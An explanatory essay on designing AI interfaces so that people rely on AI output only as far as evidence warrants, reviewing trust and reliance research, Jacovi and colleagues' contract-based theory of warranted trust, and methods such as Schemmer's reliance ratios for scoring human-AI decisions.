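# Designing AI Interfaces for Warranted Reliance Rather Than Trust

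## Trust, reliance and why the choice of target matters

Warranted reliance is the design goal that people act on an AI system's output only so far as they have evidence that the system does that particular task well. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot two questions about a medicine. She follows its answer about the maximum daily dose because it is fluent, but the answer is wrong. The chatbot then correctly tells her whether she can combine the medicine with another one she takes, and she ignores it because the wording is clumsy.

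Accepting the wrong dose is over-reliance, and ignoring the correct warning is under-reliance. A more reassuring chatbot might have led her to heed the warning, but it would also have made the dose error more likely. A less reassuring one would have done the reverse. Because no single level of trust in the product fixes both mistakes, some researchers in human-computer interaction and philosophy argue that designers should focus on what users do with each output rather than how they feel about the system. The position is now common among researchers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk warnings for people who look up health information with chatbots, reports that researchers favour appropriate reliance or warranted trust as the goal rather than maximum trust.

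### An attitude and a behaviour

Much of this work starts from a review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or taking the dose shown on the screen. Lee and See link the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

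Circumstances often prevent people from relying on automation they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

People also rely on systems they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students recognized teaching assistants' expertise but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it because it was private and always available. One called it "terrible at math" and still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is, and the study recorded the students' accounts of their behavior rather than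 observing it. The reasons they gave had nothing to do with accuracy, so making the system more accurate or explaining it better might not change their habits.

People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. This result compares different people, so it leaves open whether a given person relies more on a system as their own trust in it grows. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), giving users information about an expert system brought their confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

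### Betrayal and disappointment

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently, by asking what sort of failure each is open to. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, relying on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits, but they have stopped trusting. For Baier, they no longer rely on other people's good will towards them. Her other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their day by his regular walks. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

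Baier writes that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", which is weaker than the claim, common among later writers, that broken trust is betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that some breaches of trust only let a person down, and that betrayal needs a relationship that depends on loyalty. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post has a complaint, but has hardly been betrayed. Trust still differs from mere reliance in the way that matters for machines, since a failure of mere reliance gives no ground even for feeling let down.

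Katherine Hawley, in a 2014 paper, explained trust in terms of commitment, where Baier had explained it in terms of good will. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else gets used to eating the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague for lunch but does not trust them to provide it, because the colleague never agreed to. If the two start planning their lunches together, the colleague may owe an apology for a day without food. A shelf has no commitments, so it cannot betray the owner of a vase when it collapses.

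Hawley's account has a gap that matters for any product with a poor record. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, describes a host, Elizabeth, who orders food for an important dinner and then learns that the delivery company is sincere but hopeless. She still thinks the company is committed to arriving on time, and it is too late to do anything but rely on it. By Hawley's definition she trusts the company, which seems plainly wrong. Tallant proposes instead that trusting someone to do something means believing that they ought to do it and that they would do it if called on. Elizabeth no longer believes the second part, so she no longer trusts the company. Trust therefore also requires an expectation about performance, which evidence can support or undermine.

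Karen Jones, another philosopher whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which leaves open whether anyone can trust an AI system in this sense. Paul Faulkner avoids the difficulty by separating two senses of the word. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that things will go well, and someone whose predictive trust fails is only disappointed. Affective trust adds the thought that the other party ought to come through, and only this kind can be betrayed. The attitude Lee and See describe is close to predictive trust, so an engineer can speak of trusting an autopilot without supposing that it owes the pilot anything. Problems arise when a product's manner invites affective trust but its makers can supply grounds only for predictive trust.

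### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

Engineers took up the subject because of accidents and wasted equipment. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named several ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it.

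False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 2% of fault-free checks. Over 1,000 checks, the operator hears about 21 alarms, and 20 of them are false. The operator reasonably learns to ignore the alarm, and then ignores it when the fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

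Lee and See open with cases of too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See propose matching trust to what the automation can do, and they distinguish several ways the match can fail. The numbers below are invented and describe an AI tool that answers tax questions.

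Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. If the tool gets 70 answers in 100 right, a user who expects about 70 is well calibrated. One who expects 95 overtrusts it, and one who expects 40 distrusts it. (Researchers now apply the word to a system's own statements too: answers that come with "70% confident" should turn out right about 70% of the time.)

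Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a user has three AI tools that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and expects them to be right 68%, 70% and 72% of the time. The average expectation matches the average accuracy of 70%. But the expectations span only four points while the tools' accuracy spans 40, so the user has almost no reason to prefer the best tool to the worst.

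Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity. If the tool is right 95% of the time on filing deadlines and 45% of the time on foreign income, and half the questions fall under each, its overall score is 70%. A user who expects 70% on every question is right about the overall score but trusts the tool too little on deadlines and too much on foreign income. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system over time. If a new tax law cuts accuracy on deadlines to 60% until the next update, a user with high temporal specificity becomes warier until the update and relaxes afterwards.

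Even all of this together does not guarantee good decisions, because a user who knows that the tool is right on 45% of foreign-income questions still does not know which answers are wrong. Experimenters therefore now look beyond people's general attitude to the tool and study how they respond to each piece of advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and take appropriate reliance to mean that people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, though researchers still disagree about how to score either.

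### The case for changing the target

The simplest argument for targeting reliance is that harm comes from what people do. The chatbot user who follows an answer and takes too high a dose is in the same danger whether she felt confident in the answer or uneasy about it. A test for excessive trust would not flag the students Pal and colleagues studied, who distrusted AI but used it heavily.

Trust can also rise while decisions get worse. For example, a person working alone might decide correctly in 80 cases out of 100, while a tool is right in 65. If a friendlier interface persuades this person to trust the tool and follow it every time, their trust rating will rise, but 15 more decisions in every 100 will be wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, partly because someone may rate a system highly just for agreeing with them.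 This does not establish that designs which raise trust generally make decisions worse, but Pal and colleagues cite some evidence of harm from earlier studies, in which attempts to make AI more transparent fostered unwarranted confidence and increased inappropriate reliance.

The philosophical argument is that a tool may have no commitments to honour. If Hawley is right, asking people to trust such a tool means asking them to believe in a commitment that nobody has made. This argument is weaker than the other two, because designers can reply that they only mean predictive trust, and a company can take on commitments even if its software cannot. Still, it is a reason to ask who has committed to do what whenever a product is presented as trustworthy.

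Trust still matters, and Lee and See give the best argument for why. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and that it matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully or a situation is too unusual for a fixed procedure. It also substitutes for supervision when nobody can watch directly. Someone who could check every output would hardly need trust, but would also gain little from the automation.

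How much users can check an AI's output depends on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where users can choose case by case whether to rely on the AI, with delegated tasks such as autonomous driving, where they must decide whether to trust the system as a whole. Even in decision support, an attitude formed on one case may carry over to the next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses an experiment to test the hypotheses that the trust a user reports after one decision predicts whether they accept the AI's advice on the next, and that high trust leads to over-reliance and low trust to under-reliance.

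Making people warier of automation does not necessarily lead them to rely on it more appropriately. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. This single surprising result is weak evidence for that idea, but it is a reason not to equate a trusting disposition with misuse.

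The two sides have similar goals. Lee and See's subtitle is "Designing for appropriate reliance", and they treat trust as a means to that end. The two sides disagree about how a designer may influence trust. Reliance is warranted when it rests on evidence of performance and would change if the performance changed. A soothing voice or a polished layout can raise trust without making reliance warranted, because it would raise trust in a bad system just as well. Good evidence may also come from outside the interface. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

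This leaves designers of AI products with three questions. Is it ever acceptable to try to raise trust, for instance when users keep rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement? When is it justified to slow people down with a delay or an extra question, given that this also slows down everyone whose output was correct? And how can designers honestly signal a system's reliability when an unreliable system can display the same signal?

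## A formal theory: trust in a contract, and when it is warranted

To answer these questions, a designer needs a way to tell whether people trust a system because it performs well or because of something else, such as how it looks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) proposes one, and several later theories build on it. The paper takes a definition of trust between people from sociology and adds a statement of what the person trusts the AI to do and a condition on what caused the trust.

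### Risk and anticipation

In the borrowed definition, one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her best interest and she accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. People trust each other because it helps them predict one another and work together. Jacovi and colleagues apply both ideas to AI. The user must be vulnerable to the AI's actions, and she trusts it in order to anticipate how its decisions will affect her.

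A user is vulnerable when she thinks an outcome she doesn't want is possible. A loan officer who uses AI credit scores is vulnerable because a wrong score could lead her to lend to someone who defaults. If she thought the scores could never be wrong, she would see no risk to accept, and relying on them would not involve trust.

Some experiments leave this risk out. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if researchers ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where a mistake has no consequences, the answers measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined seven language datasets that researchers use to study AI explanations, and set rough cut-offs for how much reading each task takes and how serious a mistake would be. Only two or three of the seven met both cut-offs. In one of these, the task is to work out from a long clinical trial report what effect a treatment had.

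Distrust is more than a lack of trust. A loan officer who distrusts a scoring tool refuses to depend on it because she believes it may fail her. An officer who has never heard of the tool lacks trust in it but doesn't distrust it.

### Why the contract has to be explicit

Researchers often speak of trusting a model "to be correct". To show how unclear this is, Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time. Its errors may follow a pattern that an explanation of how it works may reveal, even though it seems obvious that nobody should trust a model that does no better than chance.

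Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan (the numbers here are invented). Half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. The model is right about 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer is right 70% of the time in both groups when she decides alone, so if she knows only the model's overall accuracy, she will ignore the model. If an explanation reveals that the model treats any irregular income as a sign of default, she can follow the model for salaried applicants and keep deciding the others herself. She is then right 80% of the time, although the model is no more accurate than before.

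"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" concludes that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users can see what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. More generally, trust needs an object, which the paper calls a contract, drawing on Hawley's account of trust as belief in a commitment and Tallant's development of that account. Trusting an AI means believing that it will uphold a particular contract, which may be a formal agreement or just a shared expectation.

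Accuracy is only one possible contract. A medical model might classify samples too poorly for clinical use but still reveal correlations that give researchers useful leads. Other contracts might cover privacy, equal treatment or reproducible results, all of which appear in the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Evidence that a system fulfils one contract may be irrelevant to whether it fulfils another.

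The contract also has to include the context. A model may classify samples well when they resemble its training data but badly when they have unusual features, even though the task looks the same. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, was equally sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and that it would crash on long ones. A single overall trust rating would have hidden both accurate expectations.

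Developers should therefore state which contracts their models can fulfill, for example in the standard documents that report how a model performs. Otherwise, users may assume a contract that the developer never meant to uphold.

### Warrant depends on the cause

A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, whereas trust is an attitude of the user, so people may trust a model that cannot keep the contract or not trust one that can.

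According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person's trust in a model to keep a contract is warranted if the model's trustworthiness to that contract caused the trust. This holds if someone could, at least in theory, change the person's trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

Their main example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and an attractive screen, so the two tend to go together, but the screen does not improve the model's predictions. If a user trusts the product because of how it looks, she will trust it just as much after someone replaces the model with a worse one, so her trust is unwarranted even if the current model is excellent. They cite a 2018 study by Ghassemi and colleagues as a real case, in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them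 significantly more accurate.

If well-funded companies usually build better models, polish is some evidence of quality, and a user who prefers polished products will choose well more often than chance. But this only works while the correlation lasts, and makers of poor products can buy attractive interfaces too. The causal definition does not count this kind of luck as warranted trust, so it is stricter than ordinary statistical reasoning and more useful to a designer who controls the interface.

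Distrust is also warranted when a model's inability to keep a contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust desirable, because an AI that keeps every relevant contract may be too hard to build. Someone who distrusts a tax tool on foreign income, where it often fails, can still safely use it for filing deadlines. So an explanation that lowers trust may be useful. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on explanations, similarly notes that explanations can help users recognize correct predictions but can also expose problems users would otherwise miss.

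### Two sources of warranted trust

Warranted trust can come from how a model reasons or from how it behaves. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind intrinsic trust. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, even if the patient could not follow them. For this kind of trust in AI, the user must understand how the model actually reached its decision, and that reasoning must match her expectations of good reasoning. For example, she may expect the number of commas in a text not to affect how a model classifies it.

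An explanation fails to produce intrinsic trust if either condition is missing. A small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, may be easy to read. But if it deals with a specialist problem, a layperson doesn't know which questions a good tree would ask, and so cannot tell whether the reasoning is sound.

Extrinsic trust rests on the model's outward behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to gain it. An expert, such as an auditor, can examine the model on the user's behalf. Developers can also collect data on how the model performs after release, or run the model on test sets, which are examples with known answers.

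Data from real use is realistic, but developers cannot choose which cases arise and may not know the right answers. They have more control over test sets and can build one to check a single contract, such as equal performance for people of different races. A good result on that test will not show that the model performs well in general.

In each case, the user has at most seen how the model did on other people's cases. Whether she can expect the same on her own depends on how good the evaluation was, so extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation. An evaluation is sound if only a model that can keep the contract could pass it. This requires correct labels, test cases that resemble those the user will bring, little change in the world since the test, and a score that measures what the contract covers. A tax tool's 95% score on last year's questions is weak grounds for trust if the law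 has since changed. Fairness is even harder to evaluate because it has several mathematical definitions and no system can satisfy them all. A tool that passes one fairness test may fail another that matters more to the user.

### Changing the system to test the trust

The causal definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, change the model's real ability, and measure users' trust again. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

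The invented figures below are for two versions of the same tool. One has a plain interface that shows users how its past answers turned out, and the other has a polished interface that does not. Users say how many answers in 100 they expect to be right. The researchers then secretly make the tool worse and ask users the same question after another month of use.

| | Answers actually right | Expected with the plain interface | Expected with the polished interface |
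|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| After the change | 60 | 62 | 83 |

Before the change, trust is equal and nearly accurate in both groups, so a single survey would show no difference between the interfaces. After it, the tool gives 30 fewer correct answers per 100. Users expect 23 fewer with the plain interface but only 2 fewer with the polished one, so almost none of the trust in the polished group depended on performance. A real study would also need groups whose tool stayed the same, because trust may change with use.

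The experiment is more informative than the definition, which only requires that some possible change in a tool's ability would change people's trust in it. Even people who trust a tool because it looks good would probably give up on it if it produced gibberish, so almost any trust might qualify as warranted if the change were drastic enough. Read literally, the definition would also count trust that rose because a tool got worse, since it doesn't require trust to move in the same direction as ability.

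*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) turned the idea into requirements for experiments. Miller, one of the four people who developed the original theory, asks researchers to vary how good the system is, make participants bear some risk, and let them choose whether to rely on the system. In one such design, participants get to know two AI agents, one of which the researchers have deliberately made worse. They then choose an agent for each new task before seeing its answer. If an explanation method works, people who see its explanations should pick the better agent more often than people who don't.

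*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to running the causal test, but it compared separate groups instead of measuring the same people twice. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant (OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since deprecated) that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

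After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students relied less on an assistant with a worse record, although 61% is still high for one that had been wrong all four times.

A second experiment was the same except that nobody told the students the correct answers. The differences disappeared, with switching rates of 90%, 88% and 89%. Because these two experiments took place at different times, a third randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of students and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

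Students without feedback could still partly tell good advice from bad when they knew something about the question. In the second experiment, the first four questions were ones they had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with them on these, the accurate version persuaded them 83% of the time and the inaccurate version 53%, because they could check the arguments against what they knew. They could not do this on the final question, which they knew least about.

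An earlier study of medical advice also suggests that readers struggle to judge accuracy from the text alone. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know who wrote the answers rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

The quiz questions were artificial, and few commercial assistants are instructed to defend wrong answers. Even so, users' reliance on the same assistant, in the same chat window, was partly warranted when they found out how its advice had turned out and unwarranted when they did not. A chat interface often cannot provide this feedback, because the outcome of a financial or medical decision may arrive months later or never become clear.

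### Restating the definition for reliance

In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, people trust an AI when they attribute human-like intentions to it and merely rely on it when they do not, as they would rely on a stool to hold their weight. They chose to write about trust because people tend to see intentions in AI systems and can feel betrayed when one fails.

If reliance means what people do, the causal idea applies to it whether or not they see intentions in the machine. A person's reliance on a system for a task is warranted if the system's ability to do that task caused it, so that a change in the ability would change how much she relies on the system. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this by recording whether students adopted the assistant's answer. In the experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one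 (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed both equally. The ratings alone would have made it look as if students relied less on the assistant that was always wrong.

The restated definition only makes sense when people can choose whether to use a system. If an employer makes a clerk use a program, she can't use it less when it gets worse, so the employer's decision is what needs to be warranted.

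Unwarranted reliance is not always harmful, either. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI largely because it was private and available, so much of their reliance was unwarranted in this sense, but they may still have been better off with a doubtful answer than none.

### Right cause, wrong degree

Trust can respond to a system's ability and still be too high. A measure of the degree of trust helps show when this matters, and *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) provides one. It also defines trust relative to a contract, and calls that trust appropriate if the probability the user assigns to the contract being kept equals the real probability.

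They then work out when a user should accept an AI's decision. Let p be the probability she gives to the decision being good, G her gain from accepting a good decision, L her loss from accepting a bad one, and C her loss from turning the decision down. She should accept if pG − (1 − p)L > −C, or equivalently if p > (L − C) / (G + L). With the invented values G = 10, L = 40 and C = 5, the threshold is 35/50, or 70%.

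Suppose a user always expects a tool to be right 15 percentage points more often than it is. If its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, her expectation falls from 75% to 65% and she stops accepting its decisions. Her reliance is warranted because it depends on the tool's performance. But at 60% she was accepting decisions she should have refused. She lost 10 points on average, when refusing would have lost her 5. When the tool is right 80% of the time, the same overconfidence does no harm, because she should accept its decisions anyway.

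In the opposite case, trust is right in degree by luck. Mehrotra and colleagues define appropriate trust as a belief that equals the system's actual trustworthiness, and point out that such a belief need not be warranted. Their example is a shopper who trusts an online shop because of its attractive design, with little evidence about the products. If she expects 80% of orders from any attractive shop to be satisfactory, and 80% of this shop's orders happen to be, her expectation is accurate. But she would expect the same from an attractive shop that was fraudulent.

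Researchers often confuse warranted trust with calibrated trust. Among the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, one defined warranted trust as a match between what a system can do and what users think it can do. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tests questionnaires, attributes a similar definition to Jacovi and colleagues. Miller keeps the causal requirement in the text but includes a table that labels all trust in a trustworthy system as warranted, which would include the lucky shopper's. The original paper encouraged the confusion by noting that some people call warranted trust "calibrated". It is clearer to use "calibration" for the match and "warrant" for the cause, because a single survey can detect a mismatch, but finding the cause requires changing the system.

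Even a well-founded expectation can mislead someone in a particular case. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the final question, which students had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. Some students had just seen the assistant get four out of four questions right. That record gave them good reason to listen and made the bad argument more persuasive, and 67% of them gave up their correct answer.

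### Who is bound by the contract

An AI model can do a task, but it is hard to see how it could have the kind of commitment Hawley describes. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a model has no intentions of its own. They place the obligation on the developer, and say they chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation.

They exclude trust in the developer from their theory. If a user trusts a model because she trusts the company that built it, they treat this as indirect trust between people and consider the question of whether it is warranted ill-defined. Trust based on an expert's opinion raises the same difficulty, since they also treat an expert's trustworthiness as a matter of trust between people. Ordinary users can seldom judge a model's reasoning or test the model themselves, so much of their trust must rest on grounds that the theory does not assess.

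*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this missing part alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives, and separates it from competence trust, the belief that the assistant has the skills it needs. The causal test works well for competence. A defender of the theory could handle motives by writing another contract, such as "recommend products in the user's interest", and checking whether the assistant keeps it. That would test the assistant's present behaviour, but would not show whether the company intends to maintain it.

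*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers are bound by more than they put in writing. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who exercises judgement over another person's interests and must act for that person. Lange argues that a developer takes on such duties by designing an assistant that appears attentive to users' interests and invites them to depend on it. Terms of service that deny any duty do not necessarily cancel these duties. This applies to a general-purpose assistant if someone uses it for months, customizes it and trusts it with personal information. Lange leaves open who would be responsible for a model that people download and run themselves.

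This identifies who is bound, but the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour are broad. They are much harder to test than a contract like the one in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a philosophy paper that builds on Jacovi and colleagues. In its example, a system must keep its rate of false positives at or below 7.5% across demographic groups. An engineer can check this requirement and meet it in more than one way, but the contract covers only what someone thought to write down.

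Assistants also make promises that nobody wrote into a specification. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI agents that make commitments in conversation that they cannot keep. "I can set reminders" only describes an ability, but "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a promise. Whether the agent can keep it depends on its tools and on whether it can schedule future actions, act after the conversation ends and remember earlier sessions. If it cannot schedule anything, the user still has good reason to think a contract exists, even though the developer has built nothing to fulfil it.

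### Assistants with no single contract

The theory fits a tool with one job, such as a credit-scoring model, because a bank can state how often the model must be right. But people ask a general-purpose chatbot about medicines, legal contracts, code and their marriages, and its maker cannot list every task in advance. Suppose the maker replaces the chatbot's model with one that is better at code and worse at medicine. Without a contract, nobody can say whether users should now trust the chatbot more or less, or even begin the three-step test.

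Jacovi and colleagues would break the question up, since they see broad trust as made up of many contracts, each with its own evidence. On this view, a programmer should trust the assistant more and a patient should trust it less. This is sensible, but it leaves users to work out which contract applies to each question and to find evidence for it. It also raises the problem of who sets the terms. In the model by Zahedi and colleagues, the contract comes from the user's idea of how the task should go, so two people could ask the same question about a dose with different contracts in mind. One might want the standard adult dose, while the other assumes the assistant remembers the kidney disease she mentioned last week.

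Another approach is to check each step a system takes instead of judging the system as a whole. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) applies this approach to an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still accurate for the old draft, and the checker may be very reliable, but the agent would be wrong to act on the record now. Its next step is justified only if the evidence is current, the agent has permission to act, and the change it would make is allowed. Trust in the checker could therefore pass the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues without justifying this step.

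Alglave and Cousot prove that, under stated conditions, a program that blocks unjustified steps keeps the agent within the application's rules. Developers have to provide those rules, along with the accepted facts about passports, the meaning of each message and the limits of the agent's authority. They can start from published government requirements for passport renewal, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no comparable set of rules.

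## Measuring whether people relied on the right answers

Researchers who study reliance usually give people questions with known answers so that they can check every decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to score these decisions, and about half of recent experiments now use it. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer.

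Only the first answer can show whether using the AI led to a wrong final answer. If a doctor who uses an AI tool misses a cancer, the tool's output may have led her to abandon a correct diagnosis, or she might have missed the cancer without the tool.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. When they agree and the person keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. From the disagreements they calculate two ratios, each between 0 and 1:

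- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her answer.

Suppose an insurance assessor decides whether each of 100 claims is genuine (the numbers are invented). She gets 70 right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right.

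| First answers | Claims | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the assessor right | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, also 0.6. Her final accuracy of 78% is better than the 70% she managed alone, but she would have reached 80% by following the AI every time.

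An older method measures how often people end up agreeing with correct and incorrect advice, without considering their first answers. By that method, the assessor accepted 72 of the AI's 80 correct answers (90%) and rejected only 6 of its 20 incorrect ones (30%). These figures make her look far too trusting because they include answers she had already reached herself, which account for 60 of the 72 correct answers she accepted and 10 of the 14 incorrect ones.

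The ratios don't show whether combining the person and the AI was worthwhile. Compared with always following the AI, the assessor gained 6 claims by keeping correct answers when the AI was wrong and lost 8 by rejecting correct advice, a net loss of 2. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the pair beats the AI alone only if relative self-reliance times the number of cases where only the person is right is greater than (1 − relative AI reliance) times the number where only the AI is right.

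Suppose the same assessor uses a weaker AI. Each is right on 70 claims, including 10 that the other gets wrong. If both ratios stay at 0.6, she gains 6 claims and loses 4, so her final accuracy is 72%, higher than either achieves alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results that are more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. By that definition, she relies appropriately on the weaker AI and inappropriately on the stronger one, although she responds to disagreement in the same way.

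### Telling good advice from bad

Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always switches scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, a person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores about 0.3 and 0.7. The ratios add up to 1 in all these cases, so a total of about 1 means the person cannot tell good advice from bad. The assessor switched in 60% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 40% when it was wrong, so her total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

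This check changes how to interpret the first experiment that used the measure. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But the two figures add up to barely more than 100%. Participants switched in 30% of disagreements when the advice was right and in 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

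A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 31% of the time if it was wrong, a small improvement. Their final accuracy was still only 56%. Participants who reported more trust in the AI adopted more of its correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. This is what one would expect if trust raises reliance without making it more selective.

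People do somewhat better on other tasks. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where their own answer was right. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and rely on the AI's advice too little.

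### Should bad luck count against the user?

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on a kind of question that a user gets right 60% of the time, and she can't tell when it is wrong. If she follows one of its wrong answers, most experiments would score this as over-reliance, even though following the assistant was her best choice given what she knew.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections to it. First, it can only be judged in hindsight. A patient who chose the best doctor in the world did not choose badly just because the treatment failed. Second, it can give opposite grades to identical decisions. Two people may submit identical loan applications and get the same AI prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the AI both times would be graded right to rely on it in one case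 and wrong in the other.

They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than she would, and otherwise follows her own judgement. It is hard to decide what evidence that expectation should rest on. If she knows only the AI's overall record, her best strategy is to always follow the AI or always follow herself, so she can't do better than the more accurate of the two. If she also looks at the particular case, she may do better. Experienced photographers usually let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it gets the exposure wrong. And someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check only the cases it passes as safe.

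The same choice can be sensible for one user and careless for another. A beginner who leaves a camera on automatic in the snow is following a good general rule, but a professional who does so is ignoring something she knows. A researcher grading users' strategies must therefore decide what each user knew or should have known.

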